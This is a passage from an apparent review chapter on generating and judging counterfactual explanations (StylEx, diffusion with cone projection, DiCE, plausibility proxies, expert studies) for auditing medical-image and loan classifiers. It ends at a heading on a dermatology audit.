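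Another filter removes any attribute that moves the output in opposite directions on different images. For example, if increasing one coordinate raises the score by more than 0.15 in 60 of 100 images and never lowers it by that much, the search would keep it. If increasing another coordinate raises the score in 40 images and lowers it in 35, the search would discard it. Lang and colleagues use this filter to avoid attributes that turn the image into something unlike the training images.

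For an audit, the filter has a drawback, because it can also discard a real feature whose effect depends on the rest of the image. For instance, extra brightness might raise a classifier's score for underexposed X-rays and lower it for overexposed ones. The filter would then hide that the classifier depends on exposure. An auditor could have experts look at the discarded attributes separately.

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx only to classifiers with an area under the curve of roughly 0.8 or more, to make sure the classifiers had learned something relevant to the task. That makes sense for research into new signs of disease, but an auditor may have to examine a poor classifier because it is in use. Several of the skin-lesion classifiers in the dermatology audit performed badly.

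Training StylEx requires gradients and internal activations from the audited model, but the search requires only the model's outputs. Lang and colleagues also trained each generator on the same images as the classifier, which an outside auditor may not have. Each new classifier needs a new generator, and Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, think this takes too many resources to be practical for anyone who has to explain several large models.

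### Guiding a diffusion model

Augustin and colleagues avoid that drawback by training the image generator without the audited model and combining the two only to produce a counterfactual. Their generator is a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove random noise from images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to classifiers that detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes.

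During training, the software adds noise to each image x₀ in T steps, until only noise remains. After t steps the image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The network learns to predict ε from x_t, which allows it to remove the noise step by step. Ilanchezian and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

To make a counterfactual, the software adds noise to the reference case, but only as far as step T/2. This removes fine detail and leaves much of the rough structure. The diffusion model then removes the noise again, and at every step the software adds a small shift towards the target class:

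shift = Σ · ‖μ‖ · (λ_c · g/‖g‖ − λ_d · h/‖h‖)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next image. The gradient g points in the direction that most increases the audited model's probability for the target class. The gradient h points in the direction that most increases the distance from the reference case, so subtracting h keeps the new image close to it. Dividing each gradient by its length gives the weights λ_c and λ_d the same influence on every image, so they don't have to be adjusted case by case.

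Most classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so the software first estimates what the image would look like without noise and gives that estimate to the audited model. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this step with classifiers of everyday photographs. For one of these, ConvNeXt, 95% of the counterfactuals were valid when it received the estimates, compared with 37% when it received the noisy images directly.

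The distance penalty trades off proximity against validity. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) tests several values of λ_d on 73 healthy and 100 diseased retinas that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that failed to change the label.

| Direction of the change | λ_d = 0.3 | λ_d = 0.5 | λ_d = 0.7 |
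|---|---|---|---|
| From a healthy retina to a diseased one | 0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| From a diseased retina to a healthy one | 6.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% |

Removing disease was harder than adding it, because a few small lesions can make a healthy retina count as diseased, but nearly all the lesions must be removed before a diseased one counts as healthy. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.2 removed the lesions but also changed the blood vessels. The team chose 0.5 after looking at the images. At the stronger penalties, traces of lesions remained mostly in advanced cases, so an auditor who keeps only valid counterfactuals may have few severe cases in the sample.

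Ilanchezian and colleagues took an average of 1.14 minutes to generate each counterfactual on one professional graphics card, or about 19 hours for 1,000. That does not include training the diffusion model, but an auditor can reuse the model for any number of classifiers of the same kind of image. Ophthalmologists found it hard to tell the counterfactual retinal photographs from real ones. However, much of what makes these images legible may come from a classifier other than the one being audited.

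### The influence of a second classifier

An ordinary classifier's gradient does not work well for generating counterfactual images. When Augustin and colleagues used it alone, the images hardly changed and resembled adversarial examples. Ilanchezian and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to add lesions to images of healthy retinas, because the lesions were barely noticeable. An *adversarially robust* classifier works much better. Its training penalises it for changing its output when an image changes slightly, and its gradients tend to follow features that people can recognise. But it is also less accurate. In the retinal study, its balanced accuracy, which weights the healthy and diseased classes equally, was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier.

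Augustin and colleagues wanted to explain the more accurate classifier with images as clear as those from the robust one, so they combined the two gradients in a step called *cone projection*. Let v be the audited model's gradient and w the robust classifier's, both scaled to a length of 1. The cone consists of all directions within 30° of v. If w lies inside the cone, the software uses w. Otherwise it uses the nearest direction on the surface of the cone:

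u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, also scaled to a length of 1.

Suppose the audited model responds only to a mole's pigment and the robust classifier responds only to the irregularity of its border. Their gradients are at right angles, so u has a component of 0.87 along pigment and 0.5 along border. Each step therefore changes the border 58% as much as the pigment. Only the pigment change raises the audited model's output, but a dermatologist comparing the images would record both changes.

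Augustin and colleagues defend the projection by arguing that any direction less than 90° from the audited model's gradient increases that model's probability for the target class. This is correct for small steps. In the example, u increases the probability at 87% of the fastest possible rate. But the argument concerns validity, and the border is still not one of the audited model's reasons.

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) generated counterfactuals for 100 everyday images and found that the angle between the gradients of the audited model and the robust classifier was more than 60° in about 97.7% of cases. Large angles are normal because a 256 by 256 pixel image with three colours has 196,608 dimensions, and two random directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Farid and colleagues also generated images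 with the robust classifier alone, which looked much like those made with both classifiers. They concluded that the changes can't be attributed solely to the audited model.

The two retinal classifiers were trained to detect the same disease from the same photographs, so they may rely on more of the same features. But the retinal images have about 150,000 dimensions, so the angles are probably large there too. The faint results from ordinary gradients also suggest that the audited model's part of each step may cause most of the change in that model's output but little visible change in the image. The robust classifier's part may produce the lesions that people notice. If so, experts would mainly be describing the robust classifier.

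A test by Väth and colleagues supports this concern. They audited an untrained network with random weights, and tried to turn images of one class into images of a similar class, such as cheetahs into leopards. The random network never assigned a result to the target class, but five other classifiers each assigned between 14% and 23% of the results to that class. When Väth and colleagues left out the cone projection, the figure fell to 4% or less for every classifier. The robust classifier must therefore have supplied the recognisable features.

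They recommend discarding any counterfactual that the audited model does not assign to the target class. This check is worth doing because it would have removed every image in the random network's test. But it doesn't solve the problem for a trained model, because an image that passes can still contain features from the robust classifier, like the border in the example above.

Leaving out the robust classifier lowered the share of valid counterfactuals for ConvNeXt only from 95% to 83%, but it lowered the share that other classifiers assigned to the target class from 28–54% to 1–20%. Väth and colleagues regard images that other classifiers do not assign to the target class as adversarial examples rather than true counterfactuals. An auditor might instead see them as evidence that ConvNeXt responds to patterns that do not define the class, though experts may still see nothing in the images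 that they can name.

Farid and colleagues propose a compromise in which the second model can block changes but not add any to the guidance. They use a diffusion model that accepts a class name or a text description. For each patch of the image, the software compares the audited model's gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model would move the image to match the description. It keeps the gradient if the angle between the two is below a threshold of about 45° to 55°, depending on the task, and otherwise sets it to zero. The method needs neither a robust classifier nor access to the audited model's training data.

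The filter improves explanations of ordinary image classifiers, but it could remove what an auditor is looking for. A diffusion model that has learned what melanoma looks like may not associate it with a ruler. If the audited model does, its gradient in that part of the image may point in a different direction from the diffusion model's, and the filter would remove it. The counterfactuals would then make the classifier appear to rely on more sensible features than it does. Farid and colleagues tested the method on everyday objects, faces, flowers and pets, so its effect on medical shortcuts is unknown.

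An auditor who uses cone projection can generate one set of images with both classifiers and another with the robust classifier alone, then have experts describe both sets. If an attribute appears equally often in the two sets, its appearance is not evidence that the audited model uses it. The model may still use the attribute, but the auditor needs a different test to show that. Repeating the process with different random noise also helps, because Farid and colleagues found that the noise influences which features appear.

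Progressive Exaggeration and StylEx do not need a second classifier, so all their information about the classes comes from the audited model. Like a diffusion model, their generators still limit which changes are possible. Ilanchezian and colleagues tried to generate retinas with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage of the disease, but only 242 of the 46,921 photographs in their main training set showed it. They added about 1,500 images of severe or worse disease from other collections, but the counterfactuals still lacked large haemorrhages and laser scars, and the classifier gave the target class a probability below 0.25. The diffusion model may have been unable to draw these features, or the classifier may not have learned to use them, and the images cannot show which explanation is correct.

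### Searching tables with DiCE

Generating counterfactuals for tabular data doesn't require an image generator, and the search can return several at once. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduced DiCE, a widely used method. It searches for a set of candidates that produce the intended output, lie close to the reference case and differ from one another. It rewards difference using the determinant of a matrix with entries 1 / (1 + distance between candidates i and j). For two candidates, the reward is 1 − 1 / (1 + distance)². In the example of the loan applicant in the population with MADs of 20, 1 and 10, the distance is the average of the scaled changes over the three features. Incomes of 52,500 and 53,500 are nearly the same answer, so that pair gets a reward of about 0.03. Pairing the income of 52,500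 with one fewer missed payment gets about 0.58. By favoring different answers, DiCE makes an auditor less likely to assume that there is only one route to approval. The original search uses gradients, but the software also offers random and genetic searches that need only the model's outputs.

### Choosing a method

Counterfactual pairs from Progressive Exaggeration suit a first look at an image classifier because experts can notice changes nobody thought to test. StylEx is better suited to following up a particular attribute, if the generator has a coordinate for it. Examining several classifiers takes fewer resources with diffusion, but with cone projection the auditor must do more work before attributing a visible change to any of them. An auditor with only query access could copy parts between images, as Guo and colleagues did with heart scans, though some of the results will be anatomically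 impossible.

| Method | What changes | Access to the audited model | What the auditor can infer from a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration, as modified by DeGrave and colleagues | The whole image, often several attributes at once | Gradients to train the generator, then outputs | The combined change moves the output across the threshold; each attribute is a candidate reason |
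| StylEx | One style coordinate at a time | Gradients and internal activations to train the generator, then outputs | This coordinate moves the output by a measured amount; the expert's name for it is an interpretation |
| Diffusion with cone projection | The whole image, often several attributes at once | Gradients at every step for every image | The combined change reverses the decision; visible attributes may come from the robust classifier |
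| Copying parts between images | One or more chosen parts | Outputs only | Replacing these parts reverses the decision; a visible join may be the cause |
| DiCE, for tabular data | One or more named features | Gradients or outputs only, depending on the search | Each combination reverses the decision; features that stay the same may also matter |

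## Judging whether a counterfactual is plausible

After generating valid counterfactuals, an auditor has to decide which are plausible enough to use. Implausible images can confuse the experts who examine them, but discarding them can remove evidence of what the audited model relies on. Researchers disagree about how strict to be, partly because they use "plausible" for different properties.

### Realism, coherence and class meaning

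A counterfactual is *realistic* if an input like it could exist. It is *coherent* if the change makes sense for the particular case, so that the result still shows the same patient or applicant. It has *class meaning* if the change matches what people understand by the new label. For example, a retina that a classifier now labels diseased should have visible signs of disease.

A counterfactual can have one of these properties and lack the others. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a mole benign, and each change in the table switches the label to malignant.

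| Change to the photograph | Could it be a real photograph? | Is it still the same mole? | Would a dermatologist see signs of melanoma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment and a more irregular border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A different mole, which is a melanoma | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ruler beside the mole | Yes | Yes | No |
| A faint checkerboard across the mole | No | Yes | No |

All four counterfactuals are valid. The one with the ruler may matter most to an auditor because it suggests that the classifier relies on a shortcut. An auditor who kept only counterfactuals with class meaning would miss that evidence.

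In the loan example, 1.01 missed payments is unrealistic. One missed payment is realistic but not coherent, because the applicant has already missed two. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, add that a plausible change may not be *achievable*. For example, a particular applicant may be unable to get more education, even though people in general can.

### Measuring plausibility automatically

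A search can return thousands of counterfactuals, so researchers usually assess plausibility with a formula instead of asking people. The formula is a proxy that is easy to compute but may not match human judgement.

One of the simplest proxies checks each value against the data. Ezzeddine and colleagues define a counterfactual as plausible if its values lie within the range observed in the dataset and an outlier test does not flag them. A count of 1.01 missed payments is impossible, but it would pass the range check. Measuring the distance to the nearest real case does not help either, because many people have one missed payment and 1.01 is only 0.01 away.

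Other proxies use density, meaning how many real cases lie near the counterfactual. The *local outlier factor* compares the density around a candidate with the density around its neighbours, to allow for some kinds of case being rarer than others. But density still favours common cases. Asemota and Hooker warn that if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest around the ethnic majority, and minorities may get worse explanations as a result. In an audit of skin-lesion classifiers, a density filter could remove realistic counterfactuals showing dark skin because the dataset contained few photographs of it.

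For images, researchers often use an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to redraw it. The difference between the original and the redrawn image is the *reconstruction error*. An autoencoder trained on handwritten fives should redraw a new five well and a three badly. A measure called IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class:

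IM1 = ‖x′ − A_target(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − A_original(x′)‖²

Here x′ is the counterfactual, and A_target(x′) and A_original(x′) are the two redrawn versions. A value below 1 means that, by the autoencoders' errors, the counterfactual is closer to the target class than to the original class. IM1 is 0.8 if the errors are 4 and 5, but it is also 0.8 if they are 400 and 500, even though neither autoencoder can then redraw the image well and the image may be unrecognizable. IM1 is therefore closer to a measure of class meaning than of realism.

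None of these proxies compares the counterfactual with its reference case. A photograph of another patient's retina could score perfectly on all of them but would not show what had to change in the first patient's photograph.

### Comparing a counterfactual with changes over time

To measure coherence, Asemota and Hooker used *longitudinal data*, which record the same people at different times. They compare the change that a counterfactual proposes with changes that people have actually undergone:

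L(x, x′) = min over I of (1/s) · Σ ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖, summed over the s people in I

Here x is the reference case, and Dᵢ is the recorded change in person i between two dates. The formula averages the differences between the proposed change and the s recorded changes most similar to it.

Suppose s is 2, and the incomes of four earlier borrowers rose by 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 13,000 in a year. Raising the loan applicant's income by 12,500 is closest to the increases of 9,000 and 13,000. The differences are 3,500 and 500, so the distance before scaling is their average, 2,000. Asemota and Hooker then divide each feature's difference by how much that feature's recorded changes vary, so features that rarely change count for more.

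The counterfactual in which the applicant is 46.7 years old scores as far less plausible. Everyone ages by one year in a year, so her extra 16.7 years differ from every recorded change by 15.7. The variation in those changes is zero, and in one experiment Asemota and Hooker added 0.00001 to each such value to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing 15.7 by 0.00001 would give a distance of about 1.6 million. Such a large distance is appropriate for recourse, but it would rule out the counterfactual that matters most in an audit.

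In one experiment, Asemota and Hooker tested a model that predicted acute respiratory failure from 1,350 features of hospital patients. The longitudinal data compared patients' condition on admission with their condition four hours later. The researchers used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients. When any feature could change, 74% of the counterfactuals changed something that had not changed for anyone in the recorded data, and about half changed a fixed feature such as religion or the hospital ward. Fewer than a third of the patients received any counterfactual that met the researchers' standard of plausibility. When only vital signs could change, every counterfactual met the standard, but DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 of the patients.

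The other experiment used a model that predicts whether an American earns more than $50,000. The dataset had no longitudinal records, so Asemota and Hooker simulated people getting older, studying and changing jobs. An ordinary search for close and sparse counterfactuals changed an immutable feature in 84% of its results. A search that used the longitudinal distance never changed one, but the average share of valid counterfactuals per person fell from 93% to 53%. With an income threshold of $30,000, which more people in the data exceed, the share fell only from 96% to 90%.

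That test included a 33-year-old Black woman whom the model predicted to earn less than $50,000. The top counterfactual from the ordinary search was white, married and 38, while the longitudinal search found no valid counterfactual for her. Asemota and Hooker attribute this largely to the lower average incomes of women and Black people in the data, a pattern the model had learned to use. If she wanted advice, she should be told that the longitudinal search found no realistic way for her to change the prediction. An auditor would learn more from the ordinary search's counterfactual because it changed her race, but it also changed other features, so it does not prove that race affected the prediction.

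### Whether the proxies match human judgement

Keane and colleagues criticise researchers for relying on such proxies without checking them against people's judgements. They note that the reasoning can be circular: a method that keeps its results close to the training data, for instance, will do well on a measure of closeness to the training data. Of the 100 methods they reviewed in 2021, only 7 had been compared with another method in a user study. They also knew of no study showing which measure of distance matches how different two inputs seem to people.

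One example from Keane and colleagues is a recording of electrical activity in the brain. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced a counterfactual at a distance of 3.88 from the original, but it contained an abrupt, unnatural spike. The nearest real recording with the other label didn't have this fault, but it was at a distance of 38.29. Keane and colleagues doubted that users would find either one plausible.

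In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues tested the proxies by asking people to make counterfactuals themselves. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. Students saw the network's label and the correct one, and edited the image with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. The researchers then ran four counterfactual methods on the same images. Min-Edit is the search that Wachter and colleagues introduced. CEM-PN and VLK add an autoencoder to keep results close to the training data, and Revise searches the internal settings of an image generator.

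People made larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes possible, and they edited less than the other half but still more than those three methods. Revise's changes were about as large as people's on one measure of distance and larger on another. In a pilot with five students and 30 simple drawings, the network labelled a drawing of a helicopter a mushroom, and people added rotor blades to make the helicopter more recognisable. The methods that returned an answer for that drawing changed a few pixels, almost imperceptibly.

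The table gives three of the scores for the digits. Confidence is the network's average certainty about its prediction over repeated runs with some of its units switched off at random. Higher values are better for confidence and density, and lower values are better for IM1.

| Source of the counterfactual | Confidence | IM1 | Density (local outlier factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
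| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people's counterfactuals are more typical of the target class than those from any of the methods, but the ranking varies by proxy. The human counterfactuals come first on two of the measures and third on density. Revise has by far the best score for density and the worst scores for confidence and IM1, so the choice of proxy alone could make it the best method or the worst.

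The human scores also need caution. Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each digit into a single image before measuring it. Averaging smooths out quirks, so the result may have looked more typical than any one student's drawing. The students were not experts in a field like radiology, and recognising a five takes no special training. They also knew nothing about how the network worked, so their drawings show what people consider a convincing five, not what the network responds to. In an audit, a difference between the two could be a finding about the network rather than a fault in the counterfactual.

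Delaney and colleagues report that earlier studies asking people to judge machine-made counterfactuals had mixed results. Participants in tests by Förster and colleagues rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. Kuhl and colleagues compared methods that did and did not take density into account, and found no evidence that people could tell the resulting counterfactuals apart.

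### Testing generated retinas on ophthalmologists

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested their retinal counterfactuals on experts. In the first test, each question showed two real photographs of retinas and one counterfactual for up to 20 seconds, and the participant had to identify the counterfactual. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with eye images each answered 80 questions. Half of the questions used counterfactuals from the diffusion method, and half used *sparse counterfactuals* from an older method. The older method alters the photograph without a diffusion model and tends to cover lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels.

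Participants picked out the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), when guessing would give 33.3%. The ophthalmologists picked out the sparse counterfactuals 90.4% of the time, and the AI researchers 80.6%. If participants recognised some of the images and guessed on the rest, they would have recognised about 4% of the diffusion counterfactuals, or 12% at the upper end of the interval. The ophthalmologists would have recognised about 86% of the sparse ones.

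The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 400 answers about diffusion counterfactuals were independent, when they came from ten people judging the same 40 images. Two of the four AI researchers also co-authored the study. The real and generated photographs were all only 224 by 224 pixels, so they lacked the finest detail that an ophthalmologist can normally use.

The test also measured only realism. Participants never saw a counterfactual beside its original, because all three photographs in a question had the same label and the original had the opposite one. They could not have noticed if a counterfactual had changed the patient's blood vessels, as long as the new vessels looked natural.

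The second test examined class meaning. Five ophthalmologists, one of them an author, judged whether 40 photographs showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral to a specialist. Twenty of the photographs were real and 20 were counterfactuals, and each set was split equally between healthy and diseased retinas. If the generated lesions had been meaningless, the ophthalmologists should have done worse on the counterfactuals. They were right 81% of the time on the real photographs and 78% on the counterfactuals, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.6).

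That result does not prove that the two sets were equally easy to grade. The odds of a correct answer on a counterfactual were 0.83 times the odds on a real photograph, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.65. Since 81% of answers on the real photographs were correct, that interval corresponds to between about 64% and 88% correct on the counterfactuals. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

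The choice of photographs affected the result too. Ilanchezian and colleagues used only counterfactuals that more than five of the ten participants had taken for real in the first test. If all the counterfactuals had been equally hard to spot as fakes, about 72% would have met that condition, so the team probably removed only the most obvious ones. On the other hand, a few of the real photographs showed very advanced disease, which is the easiest to grade, while none of the counterfactuals did. This may have made the counterfactuals look slightly less meaningful than they were.

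Ilanchezian and colleagues repeated the odd-one-out test with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The ophthalmologists did better than chance on healthy scans and on all three diseases tested. They did best with scans that the generator had changed from diseased to healthy, picking out 66.7% of them, which would mean that they recognised about half and guessed on the rest. The AI researchers did worse overall, so clinicians may spot generated scans that AI researchers miss.

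The participants said they had quickly noticed how regular the generated scans were. In scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), the bumps formed perfect waves. In healthy scans made from severely diseased ones, the generator filled the cavities with realistic tissue but did not correct retinal thickness, which clinicians use to judge whether the retina is healthy. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may have been unable to make such a large change. They also suggest that the classifier may have learned to recognise disease by texture and ignore thickness, since most of the diseased scans in the dataset showed advanced cases.

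If the second explanation is right, the most implausible feature of these scans was evidence of a weakness in the classifier. An auditor who discarded every scan that an ophthalmologist found odd would have missed that evidence.

### The case against requiring plausibility

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue that clinical plausibility matters for modelling a disease but is "not a prerequisite for model auditing." An audit examines the classifier's decision, so if a small change with no medical significance makes the classifier report a tumour, the audit should reveal it. They also object to using generators because it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the classifier or the generator.

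The method uses pixel values from real images and needs only the classifier's outputs. It begins with images that the classifier labels diseased. A program called ReX divides each image into four parts, blanks out different combinations of them and checks when the label stays the same. It subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. This yields a small set of pixels that is enough to get the label when the rest of the image is blank. In the version that worked best, blanking out only those pixels must also change the label.

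To explain why the classifier labelled another image healthy, the software finds the most similar diseased image and lists the pixel values in its set. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the set in the diseased one, and moves every pixel in the rectangle towards the closest value on the list. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 90 and the list contains 140 and 200, it moves towards 140. The software moves the pixels further until the classifier's label changes, and tries a bigger rectangle if necessary. It gives up if the image differs too much from the original. Finally, it smooths the edges of the rectangle.

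The software copies only the pixel values from the diseased image, not their arrangement. The method therefore makes the changed area resemble a tumour only in brightness.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that two existing classifiers had labelled healthy or benign. They counted a counterfactual as successful if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. The distance measure LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. The method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48.

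A GAN and a diffusion model did worse at short distances. The GAN changed the label of most of the brain scans, but its counterfactuals differed greatly from the originals and closely resembled one another. Some of the diffusion model's images were incoherent because they showed a completely different brain or lesion. When Kelly and colleagues allowed larger distances for the skin photographs, both generators succeeded more often than the new method. The researchers had trained both generators with default settings, and better-tuned versions might have stayed closer to the originals.

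These results establish that the method makes small, valid changes, but not that anyone can learn from those changes, since adversarial examples are also small and valid. Kelly and colleagues leave testing the images with clinicians to future work.

Even without a generator, the method can also introduce irrelevant changes. ReX assesses pixels by how the classifier responds to partly blank images, which are unlike any image used in a hospital. The edge of the rectangle might also affect the classifier. The published algorithm smooths the image after the classifier has accepted it and returns the result without another check, so an auditor should run the classifier again on the smoothed version.

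There are two general objections to unrealistic counterfactuals. First, experts may be unable to interpret them. The cardiologist who saw recombined heart scans objected to a double wall in the right ventricle, and it is hard to name the medically relevant difference between two images when one shows an impossible organ. Second, a neural network's output for an input unlike its training data may reveal little about how it handles data from real patients. If the classifier reports a tumour only when a brain scan contains a pattern that no scanner would produce, the auditor has learned something about the classifier's robustness, but perhaps nothing about the errors it makes in use.

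Kelly and colleagues have a partial answer to the second objection. Their counterfactuals stay close to real scans, and a classifier whose diagnosis depends on a small patch of slightly brighter pixels may be unreliable on real scans too. That depends on how often noise or a change of scanner, for example, would produce comparable patches, which their experiments did not measure.

Their argument is strongest against requiring that the change be meaningful for the class. A counterfactual with a ruler or a scanner's mark has no medical significance, but it is realistic, and any dermatologist or radiologist can name what changed. An auditor may still need counterfactuals to be realistic.

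### When a realistic image describes the wrong model

Making a counterfactual more realistic can make it less faithful. In the retinal study, the cone angle limits how far the robust classifier can pull each step away from the audited classifier's direction. Ilanchezian and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50° on healthy retinas. The counterfactuals showed no signs of disease at 15° or less but had recognisable lesions above 30°. The images became meaningful to an ophthalmologist only when the robust classifier had enough influence.

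This also limits what the grading test can show about the audited classifier. The ophthalmologists recognised disease in counterfactuals made with two classifiers and a diffusion model trained on many diseased retinas. Their 78% result is evidence that the generated lesions were recognisable, but not that the audited classifier relies on them.

Altmeyer and colleagues argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that many methods use a second model to learn what realistic data look like, so their counterfactuals can seem plausible to people without describing the audited model. They propose generating counterfactuals that are only as plausible as the audited model allows. If the model has learned a distorted representation of a disease, its counterfactuals should then look distorted.

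The same problem arises with the lender whose formula doesn't use age. If people with higher incomes are usually older, most proxies for plausibility would give a higher score to the misleading counterfactual that raises the applicant's age along with her income.

### Which standard suits which purpose

A counterfactual used to teach medical students or show patients how a disease might progress needs realism and class meaning. If it is supposed to show a particular patient's future, it should also be coherent. Which model supplied the lesions matters less, as long as they are medically correct. The tests on ophthalmologists suit these uses, and Ilanchezian and colleagues mainly had teaching and patient education in mind.

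Coherence and achievability matter most for recourse. Comparing a counterfactual with how people have changed in the past helps, but Asemota and Hooker caution that the records do not show which changes people made on purpose. For example, if one person's income rose after an inheritance, that does not show how another applicant could raise theirs.

Counterfactuals used in an audit must first be faithful to the model. They must also be realistic enough for experts to describe the change, and coherent enough that experts don't attribute it to a different patient or applicant. The change should not have to match what the class means to experts, because a change that makes no medical sense may be what the auditor is looking for. Automatically discarding counterfactuals with low density or high reconstruction error is therefore risky, since a shortcut that is rare in the data would score poorly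 on both.

An auditor can use these scores to sort counterfactuals instead of deleting them. Experts can describe the realistic ones first, then say what seems wrong with a sample of the others. If the same oddity keeps appearing, like the uncorrected thickness in the OCT scans, the auditor can test whether it comes from the generator or the audited model. The audit report should state how many counterfactuals the auditor excluded as implausible, who or what judged them implausible, and whether including them changes the findings.

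## Having experts record what changed

Once an auditor has chosen which counterfactuals to use, experts have to describe the changes in a form that someone can count. The dermatology audit by DeGrave and colleagues documents one way of doing this in detail. The team posted a preprint in May 2023 and published the audit in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. DeGrave's revised account in his 2024 dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the same figures for the protocol as the preprint but is more cautious about what some of the findings mean.

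### Five classifiers and three collections of photographs

The team chose classifiers from both academic research and the consumer market.

| Classifier | Origin | Images it was designed for | Copy used in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017, with the same training data | Clinical and dermoscopic | Public weights |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Clinical | Public weights, rebuilt in other software |
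| Scanoma | Commercial smartphone app | Clinical | Network extracted from the Android app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Clinical | Network extracted from the Android app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic | Smaller replica trained by the team |

*Clinical* images come from an ordinary camera. *Dermoscopic* images come from a tool that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. Dermoscopic images reveal finer patterns of pigment but may include ruler marks and dark corners. Clinical images show more of the surroundings, such as body hair and clothing. A classifier could learn different shortcuts from each kind of image. The team tested all five classifiers on both kinds.

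The rebuilt networks behaved much like the originals, but the audit did not prepare images the way the SSCD app does. SSCD asks the user to draw a box around the lesion, then stretches the contents into a square. The team instead cropped the centre of each photograph so that all five classifiers received the same view. The network's outputs on these crops had a correlation of 0.92 with its outputs under the team's closest imitation of the app's procedure. The audit therefore describes SSCD's network better than it describes the app as customers use it.

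The dermoscopic images came from a public collection called ISIC and the clinical ones from another called Fitzpatrick17k. The team kept only melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them, which left 20,260 images from ISIC and 889 from Fitzpatrick17k. Doctors had examined tissue to confirm 13,072 of the ISIC diagnoses, while some of the Fitzpatrick17k diagnoses may be wrong. Wrong diagnoses matter less here than in a test of accuracy, because a counterfactual depends on the classifier's output, not the patient's condition. For the same reason, the team did not expect it to matter that some classifiers had trained on these images. The lack of dark skin in ISIC is more serious, because an audit can reveal little about patients whom the images leave out.

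A third collection, DDI, contained 282 suitable photographs from Stanford clinics, with more varied skin tones and some rare conditions. It was too small to train a generator, so the team used it only to measure accuracy. The classifiers had not trained on it, and none performed satisfactorily.

### Preparing pairs that experts can compare

The generator made two versions of each reference case, one with a target output of 0.05 and the other with a target of 0.95. In one example, Scanoma scored the original photograph at 0.82, the benign version at 0.08 and the malignant version at 0.94. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, so they would not record changes common to both.

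The team chose extreme targets so that the two versions would probably fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, which was 0.50 for Scanoma. But this makes each change larger than needed to reverse the classifier's decision. An attribute might appear in the malignant version because it raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95, even though the classifier would have called the lesion malignant without it.

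The team then discarded any pair that did not cross the threshold, because the differences in such a pair may not affect the classifier's decision. Two dermatologists independently checked the remaining images for artefacts, and the team dropped any image that either of them rejected. This rule is stricter than dropping only the images that both rejected. If each dermatologist had rejected a different 10% of the images, the team would have dropped 20% of them instead of none.

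Every classifier also had to be tested on the same reference cases. Otherwise, dermatologists might notice hair more often in one classifier's pairs only because its photographs showed hairier skin. The team kept a photograph only if its pairs passed the checks for all five classifiers. If 80% of each classifier's pairs passed, independently of the others, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the photographs would remain. The remaining photographs are ones that all five generators could alter cleanly, so they may not represent difficult cases. The team ended up with 100 photographs from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k.

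### Hiding the classifier's answer

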